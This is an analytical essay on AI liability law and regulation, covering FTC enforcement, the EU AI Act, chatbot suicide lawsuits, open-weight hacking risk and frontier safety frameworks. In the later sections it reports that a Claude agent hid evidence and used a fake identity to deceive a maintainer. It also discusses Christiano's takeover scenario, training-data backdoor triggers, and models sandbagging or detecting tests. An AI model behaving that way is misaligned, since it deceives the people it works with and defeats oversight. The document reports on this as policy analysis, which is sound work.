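Marketing law requires less proof of injury. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, calls a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the seriously ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

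DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it advertised as the world's first "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its output matched the work of a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers, and may no longer claim that its service performs like a lawyer without evidence. Deception is one of the easiest harms to assess because the FTC needed only the advertisement and the lack of evidence behind it, not a customer who had lost a case.

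The FTC can also act against a practice that is unfair even if nobody lied. By statute, an unfair practice is one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Injury usually means lost money or damage to health or safety. Emotional distress alone does not ordinarily count, but a small loss to each of many people can.

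The FTC has been divided over how far this extends to AI tools. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a writing service with a feature that generated customer reviews, some full of details the user had never supplied. The complaint alleged that the feature had little or no legitimate use, and the resulting order barred Rytr from offering it. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because honest customers might also want help with a review. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC reconsidered the same product and set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. The commissioners had in effect split over Ng's point about fake reviews, that the model can't distinguish a spammer from a satisfied customer.

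Both tests can apply to AI that persuades. A companion chatbot that insists it is human, or a licensed therapist, makes a false claim much as an advertisement might. Unfairness is harder to prove. Suppose a chatbot pleads with users who try to cancel a $20 monthly subscription, and 300,000 of them stay for another month. The $6 million loss is substantial, but the company will reply that anyone could have ignored the plea and cancelled. The FTC could answer with an experiment that compares cancellation rates between users who saw the plea and users who did not. The company may well have already run that experiment to find out whether the plea worked.

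The EU AI Act, which also has rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models, has since February 2025 prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and if that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

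The Act's preamble says that ordinary, otherwise lawful advertising should not count as harmful manipulation. The subscription plea probably wouldn't be banned either, since losing $20 is hardly significant harm to one person. A chatbot that exploited what it had learned about a gambler to talk them into betting away a month's wages would come much closer to meeting the criteria for a ban. The hardest element to prove is what the person would have done otherwise. Regulators can estimate this for a large group with the kind of experiment described above, but seldom for one person.

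### Chatbots in court

The most detailed American ruling on how these rules apply to a chatbot came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking to invented personalities on the app Character.AI. The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked and later returned.

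Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, but only where those claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, a stage at which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. She therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

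Garcia objected to content in the app, namely sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway treated these as design choices and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of them. The distinction between content and design is clear for an age check but less clear for human mannerisms, which a chatbot displays through its choice of words.

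Conway also allowed the claim against Google as a component supplier to go ahead. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing hardware. The claim would not have held if Character Technologies had only used technology like Google's that was already public. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and, in a statement quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

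Conway held that Character Technologies could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company owed a duty of care because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and Conway saw no authority for requiring Garcia to show a history of heeding warnings. Conway dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case and rejected one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

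No higher court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in principle to settle other families' cases at about the same time. The ruling therefore shows that a claim like Garcia's can get past a motion to dismiss, but not that it can win. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned when the ruling came out that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

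The largest group of cases is in California. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination puts related suits before a single judge so that the parties exchange evidence once and get consistent rulings. OpenAI supported it, while the plaintiffs in *Raine* and others opposed it. Murphy did not rule on liability in the order.

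The petition that led to the order lists conversational features that the plaintiffs treat as design defects: a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that suggest human empathy, flattery that affirms whatever the user feels, a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability that can displace other people. An engineer could switch off some of these features, but others, such as flattery, emerge largely from training, which makes an alternative design harder to specify. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that nobody programs a particular answer into a language model, and that even its developers can't say exactly why it produced one word rather than another. But a plaintiff doesn't have to explain how the model works to argue that a crisis detector or an age check was feasible.

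The number of chatbot harm cases had grown to about two dozen by July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). At the time of Mondaq's survey, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and courts elsewhere had not adopted a general theory of what makes generative AI defective.

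On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The attorneys general cite OpenAI's statements to parents, the age rating it gave its app, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They contrast these with examples of ChatGPT assisting with violence, failing to discourage suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

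This applies the deception method on a large scale and avoids some of the private plaintiffs' difficulties. A state that shows that a safety claim was misleading generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Similar consumer protection suits won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants industry-wide policies.

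The states' complaints also extend beyond a single product. They cite AI agents that committed computer crimes or deceived their users, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. California's November 2026 suit over the break-in at Hugging Face is even further removed from a single product, since no consumer was using the agents involved.

### Product or service?

Many of the private suits raise the question of whether a chatbot is a product, which no appeal court has settled. If it is a service, strict liability generally doesn't apply, and the injured person has to prove negligence. Courts have typically treated software as a service. The California cases have "product liability" in their title, but OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review.

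Judges have divided over social media in the same way. One California court found Facebook more like a service than a product, and another ruled that social media platforms in general are not products. A federal court in California examined each feature separately instead of classifying whole platforms, and let claims proceed over features that resembled tangible goods. A Florida state court held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit, because the complaint was about the app distracting drivers rather than any idea it expressed.

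Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks courts lack a theory of why the distinction between products and services matters. As set out in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), he proposes asking whether someone can judge the output's safety by examining it, without looking into how carefully the provider behaved. A companion chatbot marketed to teenagers carries an implied promise that talking to it is reasonably safe, and a court can check that promise against the conversations. A short story written by AI carries no implied promise to be true, so it is closer to a service. On this view, the same general-purpose chatbot could be a product when it acts as a teenager's companion and a service when it writes fiction. That would favor assessing each application separately, but courts would have many uses to classify.

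Lawmakers could settle the matter by statute. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would class chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026) that the bill would cover both companion chatbots and general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Claude, and would apply to businesses that develop or distribute them. In mid-November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

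Whether a court calls something a product may matter less than the effort spent on the question suggests. The California court that refused to call social media platforms products let the negligence claims continue, and in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. Jurors who weigh a safer design against its cost do so in much the same way under negligence and strict product liability. The classification has more effect on who else can be sued, because strict liability extends to distributors that played no part in the design.

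A company that loses the argument over classification can still invoke free speech. In the Florida State University case, a victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over material that other people post. That defence fits a social network better than a chatbot, because a chatbot generates the words itself.

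### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive classifies software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under rules from 1985, but a substantial modification, which can include a software update, makes a product count as new. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

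A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the group the product is for, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A maker that still controls a product through updates remains responsible for defects that arise later. The developer of a defective component, which can be an AI model, is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was integrated under that maker's control and made the product defective.

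The directive's biggest change may be to the burden of proof. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the company holds all the technical records. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company doesn't. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut that presumption.

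The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. A user of a companion chatbot could therefore claim for a diagnosed illness it caused, but not for increased loneliness alone. The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so an applicant rejected by a biased CV tool would need to rely on another law. Its preamble also says that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A chatbot company could use that to revive the argument from *Garcia* that the harm came from words, not from the software that produced them.

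### What a claim depends on

A person can be compensated under any of these laws only if the product that caused the harm can be identified. This is fairly easy when one company trains the model and runs the chatbot, but harder when several companies share the work and can blame each other. The European rules on components and disclosure help, but someone still has to work out which change caused the harm.

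A lawsuit also requires a victim who knows about the harm. Garcia could read her son's conversations, but a job applicant whom a CV tool ranked 21st out of 300 sees only a rejection and may never learn that software was involved. Hazard analysis and FTC enforcement are better suited to such cases because an engineer or an official can look for the harm without waiting for a complaint.

The evidence of cause is unusually good in one respect, because chat logs preserve every word the chatbot wrote, whereas investigators of a car crash have to reconstruct what happened. But investigators can't tell from the logs what the user would have done without the chatbot. Statistics can show that a feature raised the rate of some injury across millions of users without showing whether it caused a particular user's injury. If a feature raised the number of injuries from 100 to 130, it caused 30 of them,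 but any one victim could show only a 23 per cent chance (30 in 130) that it caused theirs, and the plaintiff in an ordinary civil case needs more than 50 per cent.

Finally, the defendant has to be able to pay. In the crisis detector example, a $5 million bill gives the company a good reason to spend $2 million. But if a company worth $10 billion builds something with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is at most $10 million a year. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can reduce it, but only if an insurer is willing to cover the risk and able to pay.

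## The case for assessing general capability and catastrophic risk

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company little reason to prevent damage far larger than it could ever pay for. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, which has had this problem for decades. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a radiological accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims would receive money quickly up to the cap, but someone else would have to bear any losses above it, and the cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident does. The government therefore licenses each plant, vets the staff and inspects continuously instead of waiting for lawsuits.

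A nuclear operator is liable even when its poor security lets a third party cause harm, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be liable for misuse in the same way. Ng's comparison with motor makers implies that they should not be. The two comparisons differ mostly because a power company still guards its reactor, while a motor maker has sold the motor. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers is more like the power company. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear meltdown.

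Some harm can't be undone, however rich the defendant is. Product safety relies heavily on learning from accidents, as Cruise did when it changed its robotaxis' software. That works when the first accident is small and the maker can fix every copy. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone learned from it.

Even modest harm grows if nobody can withdraw the model. Suppose a fault in a model does $10 million of damage a month. If the company runs the model itself and fixes the fault after three months, the damage comes to $30 million. If people have downloaded the model and keep using it for five years, the same fault does $600 million of damage.

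These are good reasons to assess a technology before it does harm, but supporters of general assessment need further reasons to start with the model. Regulators approve medicines before sale one product at a time, and the reactor controller described earlier could cause a disaster even though it has only one narrow use.

### What training puts into every product

One reason to assess general capability is that some dangers exist before anyone has built a product. The EU AI Act classes a tool that evaluates job candidates as high-risk because of its purpose. But Kierans and colleagues argue that the model inside it may already have developed abilities during training that would help it deceive people or get round safety measures.

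Developers may create such abilities without intending to. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, found that its models became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it scaled up the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to Maier, nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack.

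Training can also produce harmful tendencies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that users could deal with them. A recruiter can check whether men and women reach the interview at the same rate, but she is unlikely to discover that someone planted text in the training data that makes the model malfunction when its input contains a certain phrase. The companion chatbot and the coding agent would inherit the same flaw. Users may also be the victims in some cases, and it makes little sense to make them responsible for preventing a system from blackmailing or defrauding them.

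O'Keefe makes a modest version of this argument in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Safety is "sometimes a model property", meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, while other safeguards belong in the system or its surroundings. O'Keefe thinks that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. On this view, the developer should remove the planted trigger, because hardly anyone else can, and the email filter should still catch the phishing link.

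A fault that reaches every product won't do equal damage in each. A marketing tool without internet access can't break into a bank's computers, whatever its model has learned. Testing models one by one can also miss dangers that arise when they are used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has both a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has learned from secret data on biological threats. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

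### Uses that nobody can list

Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count all the uses of ChatGPT, which might help in health care one day and space exploration the next. He said that regulating such a model use by use would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Harris was referring to the more extreme risks, and he wanted the other risks to be handled by regulating applications.

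General-purpose models are hard to regulate application by application, and the EU has already run into this problem. Its AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, by having it guess a researcher's mood through a phone camera. Dean Ball asked in Hyperdimensional whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools and workplaces, since any user could ask it to do the same. Ball prefers laws against harmful conduct, such as fraud, whatever technology people use. Such laws don't need a list of banned applications, but enforcement usually begins after someone has broken the law, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm.

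Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a use-based law that reaches too far is HB 1709, a Texas bill that was under serious consideration until mid-March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking and health care, or to opportunities such as jobs. These requirements may be sensible for a bank whose software refuses loans, but the bill defined "decision" so broadly that it also covered many smaller choices made along the way.

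When a company advertises a job on social media, the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply. The bill treated employment decisions as high-risk, so the company might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan before posting. The same could have been true if it had asked a language model to help draft the job description. Judges might have refused to read the bill so literally, but Ball and Ramakrishnan didn't think employers should have to count on that. Their example is a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted companies that the federal government classes as small, so the burden would have fallen on larger employers.

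The drafters could have avoided this problem by limiting the bill to final hiring decisions, which would have excluded the advertisement. But the bill would then have missed a model that cuts 300 applicants to a shortlist of five, even though that step rules out 295 people before a manager makes the final choice. Because general-purpose models can help with every step, drafters have to cover many harmless steps or risk missing an important one.

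Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that companies that merely use AI would have had to answer questions about technical details that even expert researchers might struggle to explain. Some companies would have given up on AI instead. Others would have left every decision about it to senior managers, although new general-purpose technologies tend to spread best when many people experiment with them.

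By contrast, only five to ten American companies develop the most capable systems. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can obtain it. If each of those businesses spent $5,000 testing whether the model could write malware, together they would spend $50 million to get the same answer. The developer could run one better test for $5 million, using a version of the model without its filters. But when the answer depends on the user, one test isn't enough. Each recruiter would still need to test the model for bias on its own applicants, so assessing developers can only partly replace assessing each use of AI.

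### Benefits and dangers with the same source

An AI system that teaches children well could also teach a criminal, because both uses rely on the same broad knowledge and ability to explain. A developer can't readily remove one use and keep the other. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht argues that product rules offer no way to weigh the benefits against the harms. A company can't escape a lawsuit by pointing to the other people its system has helped. When legislators write rules for particular harms, fraud specialists ask for fewer scams, biosecurity specialists worry about pathogens and unions try to protect jobs, but few people speak for the benefits that might be lost along with the harms.

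Leicht's argument goes a little too far, because American courts already weigh benefits under the risk-utility test, as does the Federal Trade Commission when it judges whether a practice is unfair. If the only way to make an AI tutor safe were to make it much worse at teaching, a court could take that into account. The argument is stronger when the benefit and the harm occur in different products. A judge in a case about a companion chatbot has no particular reason to consider a hospital that uses the same model, even though a change to the model would affect both.

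Leicht adds that responsibility becomes harder to assign as AI agents become more autonomous. Several people may share an agent, or its instructions may be so vague that it isn't clearly acting for anyone. Leicht would direct policy at the developers and at the data, computing power and models that go into AI, because legislators have limited political capital. Leicht admits that this means tolerating some preventable scams, job losses and crimes. The argument rests on a political judgement that Harris evidently didn't share, having told the committee that the two kinds of regulation complement each other.

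### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models are a useful test of the two views, because anyone can download and run them. A bank that builds on such a model can add filters and have staff review the output, but these safeguards apply only to the bank's own system. Criminals can run the same model without them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Z.ai can add safeguards to the version on its own servers, but it can't enforce them on copies that other people run.

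Open models also follow closely behind closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, describes three places to intervene: the training data, the model's weights or internal representations, and the guardrails around the finished system. Each can fail, so the paper recommends using all three. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without the guardrails and alter the weights by further training. The original training data is the only one of the three they can't change, although they can add to what the model has learned.

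When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it tried to limit the model's hacking ability by controlling the data. It wanted to avoid releasing an open-weight model with greater hacking ability than any existing model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding tasks.

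Moonshot then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar model trained without the cuts. The test, as Maier describes it, used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The model without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version on 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had managed 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

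The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Moonshot argued that the released model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Comparing a release with existing models is a way to assess its marginal risk, but the baseline rises as the leading model improves. Hacking ability can therefore spread quickly even if every other developer stays behind the leader.

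The example supports assessing models more strongly than it supports fixing them. Nobody could have measured the effect of the cuts by studying one bank or one software company, and Moonshot had to act before release because it could not recall the weights afterwards. But its safeguard left most of the hacking ability in place. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report published eight months earlier, had recommended openness only where society can manage the risks, and had also recommended investing in public preparedness. A developer can follow that advice only if it knows what its model can do before publishing it.

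### Christiano's warning

So far the dangers have mostly involved people misusing AI or developers making mistakes. In November 2026 Paul Christiano warned of a more extreme danger, an AI takeover. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen.

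Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that even a US president could not stop them, just as an ordinary person could not stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He also thought many people would probably die during the takeover or soon after.

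In an interview published by Patel (2026), Paul Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year on the current path. If takeover could happen only through superintelligence, these figures would imply a more than 30 per cent chance of takeover if superintelligence were developed without those precautions (0.10 ÷ 0.33).

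He argues that because developers reward a model in training for scoring well on a task, the model may learn to get the score without doing what they wanted. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a British government evaluation. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid evidence and used a second, fake identity to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. Testing may not reliably reveal such behaviour, because models can notice they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, as *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports from the lectures.

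Christiano also thinks a takeover would be hard to stop once it began. AI systems could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut them down, the public might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI, the technology companies or the government itself.

Slowing down earlier would also be difficult, because if a company held back a dangerous model, someone could steal the model or the method and continue the work. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and could have taken most of the companies' work on algorithms. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He acknowledged that few people share this view.

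The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Models have gamed tests and deceived people, and poor security is a problem whatever one thinks about superintelligence. But the claim that AI systems could defeat a government's attempt to shut them down is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

Most of the case for general assessment doesn't depend on that prediction. HB 1709 would have burdened employers, and legislators would have struggled to foresee uses, even if no AI system ever pursued a goal of its own. Criminals can do harm with a downloaded hacking model that does exactly what they ask. The argument about damages too large to pay requires an enormous harm, but a pandemic that a person started with a model's help would be enough. The prediction is more relevant to a hidden tendency to deceive, which matters most if the system could use it to gain power.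 The case for slowing all frontier development, not just testing and securing it, depends heavily on how likely takeover is.

### Forecasts, outside defences and early rules

Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely and have no track record, because the event has never happened. wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year at perhaps 20 per cent, counting death, enslavement and collateral damage such as wars. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which could be as little as about 1 per cent a year. These forecasts are of different events, but an official setting a safety budget would still have trouble using both.

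Waiting won't quickly show which forecast of AI takeover is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10 per cent a year and another at 1 per cent. The first gives a year without a takeover a probability of 90 per cent and the second gives it 99 per cent, so such a year barely favours the second forecast. For ten such years the probabilities are about 35 and 90 per cent, which is still not decisive. Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to check. Christiano said he had become more worried partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

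Some critics doubt the forecasters' motives. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the worry isn't just marketing, though it can't show that the researchers' estimates are accurate.

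Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that the scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only a few vague paragraphs on how the machines would kill everyone. Kaveh also argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, however intelligent the planner, and that a coordinated global attack would be hard to prepare in secret. This is a strong objection to forecasts of extinction within a few years. It is weaker against takeover as Christiano defines it, which doesn't require everyone to die. Nor does it require robots to do all the work, since AI systems might recruit people to help.

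Another reply is that defences outside the model may be enough. AI Snake Oil argues this for phishing, where email scanners can do what the model can't. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that society should invest heavily in resilient infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate risky models behind the frontier. Whether outside defences are enough depends on the harm. Email filters update quickly, whereas hospitals may take weeks to install a software patch. If an agent misbehaves inside its developer's network, it meets the developer's own defences first. Defenders also need to know what threats are coming, and testing new models is one of the few ways to find out.

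Early rules may also use the wrong measure of danger. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the assumption that more training computation meant more danger. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI introduced o1, which performs better when it has more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. A law could instead apply to models that show dangerous abilities or tendencies, but then a developer could avoid the law by not looking for them.

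## How catastrophic risk from a model is assessed

A developer can't so easily escape a law by not looking for dangerous abilities if it has publicly promised to look. Twelve AI companies have made such promises in frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how they test their models for catastrophic risks and what they will do about the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares these documents with practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have managed rare disasters for decades. It recommends that a developer choose which catastrophes to study, work out how a model could contribute to each, and decide in advance which test results would require action. The developer then runs the tests and checks its safeguards before deciding whether to release the model.

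### Risk models and thresholds

Most frameworks start from a fixed list of risk domains, typically cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some add loss of control over the model. Companies design tests only for the dangers on the list, so Stelling and colleagues want them to search for unlisted dangers as well, through open-ended red teaming. Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on committing to this.

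For each domain, the developer writes a risk model, an account of the causal steps from the AI model to the harm. It covers who would act, what they would need at each step, and where the AI would help them. Wang and colleagues propose much the same thing for regulators, which they call a "risk chain". Without a risk model, a test score is hard to interpret, since an AI model might answer difficult biology questions that no attacker needs to ask.

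The developer then sets capability thresholds, which are test results that require it to act. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds set in pairs, one for a "key risk indicator", a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, and one for a "key control indicator", a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. In an invented example, if the model helps novices complete half of a set of planning tasks, the filters must stop 99 out of 100 attempts by skilled testers to get that help. If they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they can.

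Each pair should follow from a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. It should also include a safety margin, because an ability may appear suddenly between rounds of tests.

Capability evaluations often begin with sets of questions, which take little effort to run, and move on to long practical tasks if the model does well. To assess the risk of people misusing a model, testers can run a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without. Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or they will measure how often it refuses instead of what it can do. Even then, a model might conceal its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

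### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a kind of attack that kills 1,000 people if it succeeds. Each group has to plan the attack, obtain materials and carry it out, and one group in ten succeeds at each stage. An attempt therefore succeeds one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent). A new model raises the success rate for planning from 10 to 30 per cent but doesn't help with the other stages, so the overall chance of success rises to 0.3 per cent.

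Added expected deaths = 20 × (0.003 − 0.001) × 1,000 = 40 a year

On average, the model causes one more successful attack every 25 years. Nobody could check that figure against a few years of experience, so the assessor has to estimate its components and combine them.

Testers can measure the planning stage directly. If 15 of 50 volunteers succeed with the model and 5 of 50 succeed without it, the difference is 20 percentage points, as the example assumes. With so few volunteers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference is about 5 to 35 points, so the added deaths could be from about 10 to 70 a year even if every other number were right.

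The other numbers are harder to pin down, since no experiment can establish how many groups will try. Suppose each of the three inputs could be ten times too high or ten times too low:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Added chance of success | 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Added expected deaths a year** | **0.04** | **40** | **40,000** |

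A tenfold error in one input moves the answer from 40 deaths a year to 4 or 400. If all three inputs err in the same direction, the highest answer is a million times the lowest, but that is unlikely if the errors are independent. If each input's true value also has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of ten of its estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on that estimate, the 90 per cent range for the answer is a factor of about 54 either way (10 to the power √3), or about 0.7 to 2,200 deaths a year.

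This uncertainty affects how strong the company's safeguards must be. Suppose it will tolerate five added deaths a year. On the central estimate, its safeguards must block the model's help in 87.5 per cent of attempts. If the true figure is 2,200 deaths, they must block it in 99.8 per cent, and if it is 0.7, the company needs no safeguards.

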